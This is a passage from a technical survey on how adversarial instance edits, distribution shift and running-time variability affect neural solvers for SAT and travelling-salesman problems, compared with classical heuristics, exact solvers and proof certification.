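Geisler and colleagues print an attacked formula with four variables that is still easy to solve by hand. The attack's edits, which included shortening $(\neg x_2 \vee x_1 \vee x_4)$ to $(\neg x_2 \vee x_4)$, lowered NeuroSAT's confidence that the formula was satisfiable from 100% to 0.59%. The attacked formula contains the clauses $(\neg x_3 \vee x_2)$, $(\neg x_3 \vee \neg x_1)$ and $(\neg x_3 \vee \neg x_2 \vee x_1)$. If $x_3$ were true, the first two would make $x_2$ true and $x_1$ false, which violates the third, so $x_3$ must be false. Then $(\neg x_4 \vee x_3)$ makes $x_4$ false, $(\neg x_2 \vee x_4)$ makes $x_2$ false, and $(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3 \vee x_4)$ makes $x_1$ true. This assignment also satisfies all the other clauses, so it is the formula's only solution. Removing literals takes away ways to satisfy a clause, so an attack can eliminate every solution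 except the one that the attack's rules preserve, which may partly explain why the network no longer finds one.

The network was harder to fool on unsatisfiable formulas. Removing up to 5% of the literals fooled it in about 30% of cases. The other attack on these formulas, adding 25% more clauses, left the original contradiction in place. Geisler and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that an unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignment for the network to find. On a satisfiable formula, the attack only has to stop the network from finding a solution in its 26 rounds. NeuroSAT typically reached its answer after about 15 rounds on clean satisfiable formulas, but on attacked ones it almost never reached the right answer, and it took longer when it did.

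Across both kinds of formula, the attacks reduced NeuroSAT's accuracy from 89% to 50%, which is what a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" would score. On formulas with 50 to 100 variables, larger than any NeuroSAT was trained on, its accuracy fell from 81% to 39%.

Most of these errors are false "unsatisfiable" answers, which a program can't catch by checking an assignment. In chip design, a satisfying assignment often describes a bug, so such an error would hide the bug.

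### Five extra cities

Attacks on tour networks don't need relaxation or sampling, because a city can move by any distance. Geisler and colleagues place five new cities at random points that satisfy the detour rule, then move them in the direction that increases the network's error. The old cities stay where they are. A move can break the rule if the shortest detour to the new city $Z$ no longer lies between two neighbours $P$ and $Q$ on the old tour. The program then moves $Z$ so as to reduce

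$$\delta_Z(P,Q) - \min_{(A,B)\neq(P,Q)}\delta_Z(A,B)$$

In the example of the square with a city just south of the centre and a new one just north of it, the shortest detour on the old tour was 0.171 km, but the detour between another pair of cities was 0.029 km. The new city becomes valid once the difference, here 0.142 km, falls below zero. The program makes at most three corrections per step and leaves out any city that still breaks the rule.

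The first target was the decision network of Prates and colleagues, which predicts whether a tour within a given length exists. Its maps had 20 to 40 cities, and the target lengths were 2% above or below the length of the shortest tour. The five added cities made the network wrongly answer "no" in most cases where a short enough tour existed, but it did better when none existed. Geisler and colleagues explain this by noting that a solver that constructs a tour can never find one shorter than the optimum, so it never gives a false "yes". But this doesn't explain the decision network's results, because that network doesn't construct a tour and can give a false "yes".

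The attack did less damage to ConvTSP, which scores every road. On maps of 20 cities, the five added cities raised its optimality gap to just over 2%. The simple farthest-insertion rule has a gap of 2.3% on clean maps of this size. Geisler and colleagues also used ConvTSP as a decision solver, by checking whether its tour was within the target length. In this role, the attack lowered its accuracy by about a tenth on maps where a short enough tour existed.

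The damage was probably limited for two reasons. Wrong scores can make a tour longer but never invalid, and the detour rule excludes every instance in which a new city changes the order of the old ones. However, Geisler and colleagues maximised the error in the road scores and measured the gap afterwards, because greedy decoding doesn't provide a useful gradient. A search aimed directly at tour length might have found worse cases.

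### Moving every city

The worst results for tour networks come from a less restricted attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Solve Travelling Salesman Problem with Hardness-Adaptive Curriculum*, move all the cities of a map and don't need to know the shortest tour. They measure how hard a map $X$ is for a network by comparing the average length $C$ of its tours with the length $C'$ that an improved copy of the network achieves after a few more training steps:

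$$H(X) = \frac{C(X) - C'(X)}{C'(X)}$$

If the network's tours average 62 km and the copy's average 56 km, the hardness $H$ is 10.7%. The copy's tours can't be shorter than the shortest tour, so $H$ never exceeds the true gap, which would be 24% if the shortest tour were 50 km. The attack moves the cities in the direction that increases $H$, then rescales the map to fit a square with sides of length 1.

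Zhou and colleagues applied a version of this attack to POMO, using the average length of several sampled tours in place of the length of the copy's tour. They tested 1,000 maps of each size, with a separately trained POMO for each size, and let POMO solve eight flipped and rotated versions of every map. They also attacked vehicle routing, where several vehicles with limited capacity serve the customers, by changing the locations and sizes of the orders. The table shows the average gaps in percent, relative to Concorde for the travelling salesman problem and to a genetic search program for vehicle routing.

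| Problem | Cities or customers | POMO, clean | POMO, attacked | LKH-3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 100 | 0.144 | 35.803 | 0.002 |
| Travelling salesman | 200 | 0.736 | 63.477 | 0.005 |
| Vehicle routing | 100 | 1.209 | 3.983 | 0.344 |
| Vehicle routing | 200 | 2.122 | 16.173 | 0.761 |

The attacked travelling salesman maps still have short tours, which LKH-3, a conventional heuristic, finds easily. With a gap of 35.8%, POMO would return a tour of almost 68 km where a 50 km tour exists.

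These changes are not small, however. The attack has no strict limit on how far a city can move, which Zhou and colleagues defend by arguing that every arrangement of cities is a valid instance. In their main experiments, they take a single step with a step size between 1 and 100, on a map only 1 unit wide. One large move can squeeze all the other cities together, because the map is rescaled afterwards. Suppose three cities have the horizontal coordinates 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the gradient is 0.021 for the third city and zero for the others. A step size of 100 moves the third city to 3.0. Rescaling then puts the cities at 0, 0.107 and 1, which reduces the distance between the first two from 0.3 to about 0.11.

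This suggests that many attacked maps contain tight clusters, which are a known weakness of POMO. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, found that POMO trained on evenly spread cities builds its tours in a fixed clockwise sweep, moving back and forth between the edge of the map and its interior. On clustered maps, this makes it jump unnecessarily between clusters.

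The 35.8% for POMO and the 2% for ConvTSP can't be used to rank the two networks, because POMO was tested on a new map and ConvTSP on an existing map with five cities added.

A third attack, by Lu and colleagues, makes only changes that cannot lengthen the optimal tour, which brings it closer in strictness to the five-city test. It halves up to ten distances in asymmetric instances. A second network learns by trial and error which distances to halve, so the attack can be used even on solvers that have no gradient. Zhou and colleagues ran it on 20-city instances against MatNet, a network that reads a table of distances instead of coordinates. MatNet's gap rose only from 0.784% to 0.931%. When MatNet was allowed 16 attempts at each instance, the attack did not widen the gap, which was 0.056% on clean instances and 0.053% on attacked ones.

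### Are newer networks any better?

Nobody appears to have published a gradient attack on DIFUSCO or another diffusion solver for tours, on QuerySAT, or on the SAT networks of 2025 and 2026. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, from January 2026, comes closest. It applies the coordinate attack to three networks built on POMO that balance several goals at once, such as two different kinds of travel cost. It measures quality by how much of the range of possible trade-offs the solutions cover. On this measure, the attacks left one network 4.3% behind a conventional solver on vehicle routing, and another 7.1% behind on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit. Drawing the instances from three standard skewed distributions generally did little harm, so chosen changes were much more damaging than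 arbitrary ones, as with NeuroSAT. Because these gaps don't measure tour length, they are not evidence that the three networks are more robust than POMO.

Other recent work uses "robustness" for different tests. *CADO* (2026) tests the effect of flawed training data. When DIFUSCO was trained on tours that were on average 1.36% too long, its gap on 100 cities without 2-opt was 11.84%. Ba and colleagues propose evaluating routing networks on unfamiliar maps, on speed, and on whether they solve every instance in scope, but not on changes chosen to mislead them.

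For diffusion solvers, the best indirect evidence comes from DIMES, which also produces a heatmap. Zhou and colleagues tested it on the 100-city maps they had designed to mislead POMO. With greedy decoding, its gap rose from 14.65% to 19.29%, so the maps were also harder for a network the attack had not targeted. With tree search, the gap rose only from 0.05% to 0.19%. The diffusion solver DIFUSCO also uses local search after producing its heatmap, so search would probably remove most of the added error there too. But that would be weak evidence about the network itself, since tree search does well even without a learned heatmap.

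QuerySAT's only possible error is failing to find a satisfying assignment when one exists, which is the error that the attack on NeuroSAT caused most often. Every step of QuerySAT's computation has a gradient, so the same attack method should apply to it. Extra rounds help QuerySAT on large formulas, but whether they would also help it recover from an attack is an open question.

### Does it matter if nobody attacks a delivery planner?

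An obvious objection to these attacks is that a delivery company has no enemy who places customers at coordinates chosen to lengthen its routes. Such an enemy would also need the network's weights or a similar network to practise on. Zhou and colleagues accept that there may be no attacker in practice, but they recommend attacks as a check before deployment because new customers could happen to live in places where the network does badly. How much this matters depends on how often harmful instances arise by chance.

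Random edits harm NeuroSAT much less than chosen ones. Randomly editing 5% of the literals lowered its accuracy on satisfiable formulas by only five percentage points. When only 1% of the literals could be changed, it took more than a thousand random tries on average to match the attack. At that rate, a company would rarely meet such a case if it solved a handful of formulas a day, but would meet them constantly if it solved millions. This assumes that real changes to formulas resemble random edits, which is unlikely because engineers change formulas systematically.

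For tours, the objection is weaker, because POMO can fail badly on real maps without any attack. Zhou and colleagues trained POMO on 100-city instances and tested it on TSPLIB, a standard collection of instances from various sources. On 16 of the 17 instances with 100 to 152 cities, its gap was at most 1.25%. On the other, bier127, a map of 127 beer gardens around Augsburg, its tour was 12.48% too long. The number of cities does not explain the failure, because the gap on a different instance with 130 cities was 0.15%. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect on artificial maps. A network trained on evenly spread cities had a gap of 1.7% on such maps and 20% on maps with widely separated clusters. *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) also reports that existing networks have poor worst cases on realistic distributions of cities.

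A company could protect itself by also running a conventional solver and keeping the shorter tour. On the attacked maps with 100 cities, LKH-3 solved all 1,000 in about two minutes on 32 processor cores, and its tours were on average 0.002% longer than the shortest. Zhou and colleagues object that conventional solvers can be fragile too, and that new kinds of problem may not have one. This objection is not convincing for the travelling salesman problem, but it is stronger for routing problems with unusual constraints, where the network may be the only fast solver available.

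## Do small changes also mislead classical and exact solvers?

Experiments give some support to Zhou and colleagues' objection that conventional solvers can be fragile too. Lu and colleagues attacked heuristics, exact solvers and a network in 14 combinations of solver and problem, and the average result got worse in all 14. But unlike a network, an exact solver that does badly under a time limit still finds the right answer if it gets more time.

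### Finding harmful edits without a gradient

Conventional solvers have no gradient for an attack to follow, so Lu and colleagues treat the solver as a black box. They edit the instance, run the solver and look for edits that make its answer worse. All edits obey the no-worse-optimum rule, so the best achievable answer can only stay the same or improve. They tried random search, beam search, simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a less harmful edit to avoid getting stuck) and a GNN trained by reinforcement learning, which was rewarded for how much worse it made the solver's answer. The GNN usually worsened the answers most.

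In two of the four problems, an edit removes an ordering requirement between two jobs (scheduling) or halves a distance (the asymmetric travelling salesman problem). The third problem, maximum coverage, is to choose at most $k$ sets so that the items they contain have the largest possible total weight, and an edit adds an item to a set. Suppose that $k = 2$, that every item has weight 1, and that the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3}. A greedy program that always takes the set with the most uncovered items chooses the first two and covers all six items. If an attacker adds items 4 and 5 to the third set, the program takes that set first and covers only five items, although the first two sets still cover six. The fourth problem is a harder version with black and white items, where the goal is to cover as much black weight as possible without covering more than $k$ white items.

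For asymmetric tours with 100 cities, the attack could halve up to 20 distances. This made tours longer on average by 0.6% for LKH-3, 2.0% for MatNet and 5.0% for the nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest unvisited city. Random edits shortened the tours of all three by 0.2% to 0.3%, as expected when some distances get shorter.

For the coverage problems, Lu and colleagues tested three branch-and-bound solvers for integer programs: the commercial Gurobi and the open-source SCIP and CBC. All three are exact, but they had at most five seconds per instance. The table shows how much of the covered weight the most effective attack removed.

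| Problem | Solver | Time limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage, 100 sets | CBC | 0.5 s | 30.0% |
| | SCIP | 0.5 s | 4.6% |
| | Greedy rule | none | 1.5% |
| | Gurobi | 0.5 s | 1.1% |
| Black and white items, 30 sets | Gurobi | 1 s | 24.4% |
| | Greedy rule | none | 4.8% |
| Black and white items, 60 sets | Gurobi | 2 s | 12.5% |
| Black and white items, 100 sets | Gurobi | 5 s | 11.8% |

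On some attacked instances, CBC found no valid solution in time, although any $k$ sets would have been valid. The study's best-known claim, repeated in the 2023 version, *ROCO*, is that Gurobi can lose over 20%. This comes from the 24.4% in the table, which is an average over ten test instances of one problem, at the smallest of three sizes and with a one-second limit. The formulation that Lu and colleagues give for this problem multiplies variables where linear constraints would do, which probably slowed Gurobi down. On the two larger sizes, Gurobi did worse than a greedy rule even before the attack, so the time limit was already too short.

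### An early stop is different from a wrong answer

When Lu and colleagues removed the time limit, Gurobi solved the attacked instances correctly, but it took much longer than on the clean ones. Even when Gurobi stops early, it reports a bound on the best possible value, so the user can decide whether to keep it running.

By contrast, nothing in the output of POMO or NeuroSAT showed that their answers on attacked instances were bad. LKH-3 held up well in these tests, and its preprocessing computes a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. Comparing a tour with that bound gives the most by which it could exceed the shortest length, but LKH-3 doesn't prove its tours optimal, so finding the exact gap requires an exact solver.

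### Running times are erratic without any attack

An exact solver's running time can change enormously even when nothing important about the instance has changed. Researchers first studied this in SAT solvers that backtrack but don't learn clauses. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) recounts that Gomes and Selman ran such solvers on satisfiable formulas with different random seeds and found that the running times had a *heavy-tailed* distribution. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) defines a heavy-tailed distribution as one in which the probability of exceeding a time $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

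Suppose the probability that a run takes longer than $t$ seconds is $1/t$, for $t \geq 1$. Half of all runs finish within 2 seconds, but one in 20 takes longer than 20 seconds and one in 10,000 takes longer than 10,000 seconds. The average running time is infinite. A program that restarts with a new seed every 2 seconds until it finishes takes longer than 20 seconds only if ten attempts in a row fail, which happens with probability $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Its average running time is under 4 seconds.

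This is one reason why SAT solvers restart, but it doesn't fully explain why restarts help modern ones. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* points out that restarts also help clause-learning solvers that make no random choices.

Small changes can also greatly alter an integer-programming solver's running time. Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *When Solvers Get Moody*, ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 instances from a standard library, changing only the random seed, which also reordered the variables and constraints. On one instance, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 hit the four-hour limit, and the number of subproblems in the search ranged from 2,837 to almost 3.8 million. On another, previously unsolved instance, two of the 100 runs proved optimality, one in about two minutes and the other in almost three hours. Many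 other instances were stable, and size alone did not predict which were unstable.

Adegbindin and colleagues link the instability to ties. When several variables look equally good to branch on, or the linear program has many equivalent solutions, an irrelevant detail such as the order of the constraints decides which one the solver uses, and the searches diverge. Averages over many instances can hide this. In *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026), Gurobi solved 385 to 390 instances with each of five seeds, but it solved 376 instances with all five seeds and 400 with at least one.

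This makes the results of Lu and colleagues harder to interpret, because a search for harmful edits also picks out unlucky runs. On the smallest instances with black and white items, random edits increased Gurobi's covered weight by 2% on average, but keeping the worst of 250 random trials reduced it by 10%. Trying 250 seeds on the unchanged instance might also find a run much worse than usual. Lu and colleagues don't report that comparison, so part of the loss they attribute to the edits may be ordinary variation.

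### Small maps that take Concorde days

Concorde's running time is usually predictable on random maps. According to *Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020), the median for $n$ evenly spread cities is about $0.21 \times 1.24^{\sqrt n}$ seconds, or about three minutes for 1,000 cities and about an hour for 2,000.

Hougardy and Zhong (2018), in *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem*, designed far harder maps. They placed cities at regular intervals along the sides of an equilateral triangle and along the three lines from its corners to its centre. Concorde needed several days to solve a map of about 200 cities, more than a million times as long as it needed for a TSPLIB instance of similar size.

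The reason is the lower bound on tour length. Concorde's branch-and-cut method uses a linear program. With every cut that requires at least two roads between a group of cities and the rest, the program's minimum is close to the length of the shortest tour on most maps. Hougardy and Zhong proved that on suitable maps of their type, the shortest tour approaches 4/3 of this minimum as the number of cities grows, so a 4,000 km tour would have a bound of only about 3,000 km. Concorde has to close the remaining gap with other cuts and with branching.

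*Lower Bounds on the Integraliy Ratio of the Subtour LP* (2021) found even harder maps, with the cities on three lines. With 52 cities, Concorde took more than two days, compared with about 10 seconds for a map of Hougardy and Zhong's type. Small changes in the number of cities on each line greatly changed the running time, and one map with only 36 cities took more than 1,000 seconds. These maps are artificial, and a delivery company is unlikely to encounter one, but they show that the number of cities is a poor guide to how long a proof will take.

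### Exact solvers have bugs

Bugs in an exact solver's code can make its answers wrong, and these programs are large and heavily optimised. The organisers of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2025), which is for solvers of linear inequalities over true-or-false variables, disqualified 6 of 67 solver versions. A year later, they warned in *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) that an "unsatisfiable" answer "is not reliable" when the only check is that no other solver has found a solution.

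Certificates solve this problem by letting us trust a much simpler checker instead of the solver. For SAT, the proof lists the clauses the solver learned. To check a clause, the checker assumes it is false and applies unit propagation. If this leads to a conflict, the clause follows from the earlier ones. For the unsatisfiable formula in the first section, the solver learned $(\neg x_1)$. Assuming this clause is false makes $x_1$ true, which leads to the same conflict the solver found, so the clause is valid. With $(\neg x_1)$ added, propagation leads to a conflict without any assumption, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking requires no guessing and doesn't depend on how the solver found the clauses.

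The SAT Competition, the field's main contest, has required proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013 and from every Main track entrant since 2020 (SAT Competition, *Certified UNSAT*, 2020). Its 2026 rules disqualify a solver for a single wrong answer or wrong certificate (SAT Competition, *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*). Entrants choose from several formally verified checkers, each with a computer-checked proof that it accepts only correct proofs.

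In the 2025 SAT Competition, solvers had 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas, and proof checkers had 45,000 seconds (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). If the checker ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved. The winner, a variant of Kissat, solved 327. NeuroSAT could not compete under these rules because it produces no proofs and its wrong "unsatisfiable" answers would disqualify it.

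Czerner, Esparza and colleagues report in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2026) that the largest proofs in recent competitions are approaching a terabyte. Only the Main track, for sequential solvers, requires proofs, so the most powerful solvers, which run on many processors at once, do not have to produce them. Mallob won the 2026 track for 32 processor cores. Its developers also entered a version that checks its proofs while it runs. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), this version was much weaker but gave "extremely high confidence" in its results.

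The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) allows a more direct comparison, because some solvers entered both with and without proofs. It also includes optimisation problems, for which a proof has to show that no better solution exists. Some of the instances submitted in 2026 are encodings of TSPLIB problems. The table shows the number of instances solved in an hour, with up to five more hours for checking the proofs. Versions of RoundingSat solved the most instances with checked proofs.

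| | Decision (492 instances) | Optimisation (585 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver overall, without proofs | 399 | 369 |
| RoundingSat, without proofs | 393 | 321 |
| RoundingSat, writing proofs | 392 | 318 |
| RoundingSat, counting only checked answers | 387 | 317 |

RoundingSat solved four to six fewer instances when its proofs had to be written and checked. For optimisation, the larger drawback is that the best solvers don't produce proofs at all. One new solver, AY, wrote optimisation proofs that the checker did not validate.

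A certificate proves something only about the formula the solver received. If an engineer makes a mistake translating a chip design into a formula, the proof will still be correct, but the conclusion about the chip may be false.

### Certifying the tour of 85,900 cities

Concorde's largest result took about 136 years of processor time, so hardly anyone could check it by repeating the computation. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues therefore published data that let others verify the result with a much shorter computation (*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, 2009). The data are the tour, the tree of subproblems and the numbers that prove a lower bound for each subproblem.

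One potential source of error is rounding. Programs for linear programming use floating-point numbers, so a computed "lower bound" can be slightly too high, and the solver might then drop a subproblem that contains a shorter tour. Concorde avoids this with a bound that is valid even if the numbers behind it are inaccurate. In its simplest form, without any cuts, every city $v$ gets a number $y_v$. If $c_{uv}$ is the distance between cities $u$ and $v$, every tour of length $L$ satisfies

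$$L \;\ge\; 2\sum_v y_v \;-\; \sum_{u,v} \max(0,\; y_u + y_v - c_{uv})$$

A tour uses two roads at every city, so adding up $y_u + y_v$ over its roads gives the first term. For every road shorter than $y_u + y_v$, the second term subtracts the difference, counting each pair of cities once. For the 3 km by 4 km rectangle, setting every $y_v$ to 2 gives $16 - 2 = 14$ km, because each of the two 3 km roads is 1 km shorter than $y_u + y_v$. This equals the length of the shortest tour. If rounding errors had changed every $y_v$ to 1.9, the bound would be 13.6 km, which is weaker but still true. The checker calculates the bound in fixed-point arithmetic, which adds and subtracts without rounding.

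For the 85,900 cities, the linear program contains 18,312 cuts, and the checker has to confirm that every tour satisfies each of them. Most match known types, but checking each of the other 826 requires solving a small travelling salesman problem. The resulting bound is about 963 units, or 0.0007%, below the tour's length of 142,382,641. The tree of subproblems closes this gap. All distances are whole numbers, so it is enough to show that every subproblem has a bound above 142,382,640.

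The check took 569 hours on one processor, about 2,000 times less than the original computation, and nearly all of that time was spent on the 826 small problems. The checker has 6,646 lines of code and doesn't use a linear-programming solver. Unlike SAT Competition's checkers, it has no formal proof of correctness, so anyone who doubts it has to read the code.

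## Do the networks hold up on larger or differently distributed instances?

A network can also fail on unaltered instances because they are larger than its training instances or come from a different source. Users are more likely to encounter this kind of distribution shift than an attack, since most networks are trained on small, randomly generated instances. Conventional solvers need no training data, but their performance also varies with the type of instance.

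### Larger and denser random formulas

Random formulas make a convenient test because a single number largely sets their difficulty. This is the *clause density*, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. Any given assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with $n$ variables and density $\alpha$ has on average

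$$2^n\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha n}$$

satisfying assignments. For densities above 5.19, this average shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The actual limit is lower, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. Large random 3-SAT formulas almost always have a solution below a density of about 4.267 and almost never have one above it. For 4-SAT, with four variables per clause, the limit is about 9.931. The hardest formulas to solve lie just below the limit, where solutions exist but are rare.

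Skenderi and colleagues generated formulas at 21 densities, from 3 to 5 for 3-SAT and from 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. They trained NeuroSAT and QuerySAT without labels on formulas with 16 to 256 variables, using 168,000 formulas for 3-SAT and 84,000 for 4-SAT. They tested both networks on new formulas of the same sizes and on larger ones with 512 and 1,024 variables. Both networks ran for the recommended two rounds per variable. The benchmark also contains formulas with up to 16,384 variables, mainly as a challenge for future networks.

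The strongest competitor was Focused Metropolis Search (FMS), a local search that needs only a few lines of code. At each step, it picks a random variable from a random violated clause. If flipping the variable wouldn't increase the number of violated clauses, FMS flips it. If the flip would add $k$ violated clauses, FMS makes it with probability $0.37^k$ for 3-SAT, so a flip that adds two goes ahead about 14% of the time. These occasional bad moves keep the search from getting stuck. Simulated annealing works similarly, but it can flip any variable and accepts fewer bad moves over time.

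The table shows the percentage of satisfiable formulas that each method solved.

| Method | 3-SAT, up to 256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT, up to 256 variables | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5 | 71.1 | 47.5 | 15.3 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 89.6 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 95.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| FMS | 99.98 | 99.8 | 95.2 | 98.6 |

NeuroSAT did poorly as size increased, solving fewer than one in six of the larger 4-SAT formulas. QuerySAT lost only a few percentage points on them, but it was already well behind FMS on the sizes it was trained on. The networks therefore had trouble with harder formulas as well as larger ones. Most earlier papers tested networks only on 3-SAT, where the differences between methods are smallest.

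In this benchmark, Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable if any tested method, including an extra run of FMS with ten times as many steps, found a solution. Satisfiable formulas that no method solved are therefore left out, which makes all the percentages too high. This may be why FMS appears to do better on the larger 4-SAT formulas than on the smaller ones. The effect on the smaller 4-SAT formulas is limited, because the methods together solved 19,806 of the 21,000. Even if all the others had solutions, FMS would still have solved 90%, QuerySAT 63% and NeuroSAT 45%. The rule also doesn't exclude any formula that a network solved.

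### The density at which each method stops working

The percentage of formulas solved, averaged over many densities and sizes, depends on how many easy formulas the test contains. Skenderi and colleagues therefore also estimated each method's *algorithmic threshold*, the density up to which it solves typical formulas when they are very large. For each formula size, they plotted the share of formulas solved against the density. The curves get steeper as the formulas grow, and for a well-behaved method they all cross at about the same density. As formulas grow, the share solved rises below the crossing and falls above it, so in the limit of infinite size the curve would become a step at that density.

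For 4-SAT, the method gives only an upper bound of about 8.1 on NeuroSAT's threshold, because the network's curves keep moving towards lower densities as the formulas grow. The table also shows the average time per formula with 1,024 variables, at a density of 4.1 for 3-SAT and 9.4 for 4-SAT. *Survey propagation* is a classical method in which variables and clauses exchange messages according to fixed formulas from statistical physics.

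| Method | 3-SAT threshold | 4-SAT threshold | 3-SAT time (s) | 4-SAT time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 | 14.6 | 24.9 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | 134.4 | 322.5 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Survey propagation | 4.2 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| FMS | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Limit of satisfiability | 4.267 | 9.931 | | |

QuerySAT's threshold is close to that of FMS for 3-SAT but far below it for 4-SAT. For example, a typical 4-SAT formula with 10,000 variables and 95,000 clauses has a density of 9.5 clauses per variable and almost certainly has a solution. That density is within the range of FMS but well beyond that of QuerySAT.

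QuerySAT took over 70 times as long as FMS on 3-SAT and 85 times as long on 4-SAT, without counting training. These results weaken the usual argument that networks are fast. Skenderi and colleagues list only a 32-core processor for these runs, so a graphics processor might narrow the gap. But QuerySAT was also much slower in a related test where it did run on a graphics processor, on formulas that encoded graph colouring. With three colours and 1,024 nodes, it took 5 seconds per graph, while FMS took 0.006 seconds on a conventional processor.

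The colouring test also shows how the networks handle structure, because colouring formulas look quite different from random ones. Even after training on them, QuerySAT solved only 63% of the solvable three-colour problems and 39% of the five-colour ones on graphs with up to 256 nodes. With 512 and 1,024 nodes, it solved 22% of both. FMS solved 98% or more of these larger problems. QuerySAT's original code didn't work on colouring formulas, so Skenderi and colleagues rewrote it, and some of the weakness may come from their version.

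### From random maps to standard benchmarks

Networks for the travelling salesman problem usually train on cities spread evenly over a square. *FrontierCO*, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, instead tests released networks on maps from established collections. Its "easy" set has 29 TSPLIB maps with known shortest tours and 1,002 to 18,512 cities each. Its "hard" set has 19 artificial maps with 10,000 to 10 million cities each. Each solver had an hour per map on one processor core, and the networks also had a graphics processor.

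One of these networks, LEHD, builds a tour city by city like the attention model, but recomputes the states of the remaining cities at every step. It then repeatedly rebuilds parts of the tour. Its published gap on a standard test with random maps was 0.72%. SIL is a network designed to use much less computation per city on large maps. The table shows the average primal gaps in FrontierCO, in percent.

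| Solver | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| 2-opt without a network | 20.09 | not reported |
| LEHD | 10.23 | 76.84 |
| DIFUSCO | 4.19 | 69.04 |
| SIL | 2.51 | 21.34 |
| LKH-3 | 0.03 | 2.89 |

The primal gap $p$ is smaller than the usual optimality gap $g$, because it divides by the longer tour. For a single tour, the two are related by

$$g = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A primal gap of 4.19% corresponds to an optimality gap of 4.37%, and a primal gap of 20.09% corresponds to an optimality gap of 25.1%. The difference between the two measures is too small to affect the ranking on the easy set.

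On the hard set, the averages mostly reflect failures, because Feng and colleagues assign a gap of 100% whenever a solver runs out of time or memory before it has a valid tour. DIFUSCO's average of 69.04% and standard deviation of 45.57 points are almost exactly what 13 failures on the 19 maps and gaps of about 2% on the other six would produce, with the failures alone contributing 68 points to the average. If so, DIFUSCO failed on most maps but made good tours on the rest. LEHD also had failures. Building one tour of the largest map would have taken 10 million runs of its network, and an hour was not enough.

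In the comparison with 2-opt, removing DIFUSCO's network raises the gap from 4.19% to 20.09%, so the network does improve the tours. However, LKH-3 reaches a gap of 0.03% without any network. On the typical map in the easy set, LKH-3 took about a minute and DIFUSCO about nine minutes.

Networks might still be useful when speed matters more than quality, so Feng and colleagues also ran fast versions of the solvers on 11 TSPLIB maps. On the map with 18,512 cities, LKH-3 reached a gap of 1.22% in 5 seconds, DIFUSCO reached 30.67% in over 4 minutes, and LEHD reached 29.64% in 79 minutes. SIL, the most consistent network, reached 5.56% in 41 seconds.

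DIFUSCO's results in this test were also unpredictable. Its gap was between 3% and 5% on four of the 11 maps and above 28% on five. The number of cities doesn't explain the difference. The gap was 3.20% on a map of 15,112 places in Germany and 30.67% on another German map with 18,512.

Instances can also differ in structure because their distances don't come from a map. Feng and colleagues tested RRNCO, a network built for realistic asymmetric distances, on instances from crane scheduling, robot movement and data compression. Its gap was 1.42% with 131 cities and 15.46% with 323 to 932 cities, compared with 0.00% and 0.08% for LKH-3.

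### Separating size from structure

FrontierCO's maps differ from the training maps in both size and structure. The evaluation by Ba and colleagues partly separates the two because it covers both random and benchmark maps. They first ran the networks in the conventional way, on evenly spread random cities, with each solver's preferred settings. Most of the networks that improve a tour step by step came close to LKH-3. They then ran released models on 228 benchmark maps with up to 100,000 cities, taken from TSPLIB, national maps, chip designs and a set of artificial clustered maps.

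The second test has stricter rules. A solver must use one model for all maps, although Ba and colleagues picked the best released model for each solver. Solvers may not add 2-opt or generate extra tours from flipped or rotated maps. A run fails if it exceeds the graphics card's memory, takes more than 10 hours or produces a tour more than twice as long as the best known one.

The table compares the percentage gaps on random maps and on benchmark maps of similar size. DRHG repeatedly removes part of a tour and uses a network to repair it. GenSCO repeatedly disrupts and regenerates a tour. FT2T is the diffusion-based solver, and PCI reuses its trained network. Random insertion, which uses no network, adds the cities in random order, placing each where it lengthens the tour least.

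| Solver | Random, 1,000 cities | Benchmark, 1,000–9,999 | Random, 10,000 cities | Benchmark, 10,000–100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 13.10 | 15.32 | 13.97 | 16.37 |
| DRHG | 0.42 | 1.46 | 1.80 | 4.46 |
| SIL | 0.38 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 4.55 |
| LEHD | 0.73 | 10.87 | not reported | 24.02 (solved 9 of 50) |
| GenSCO | 0.03 | 35.46 (solved 104 of 109) | not reported | 35.17 (solved 25 of 50) |
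| FT2T | 0.59 | solved none | not reported | solved none |

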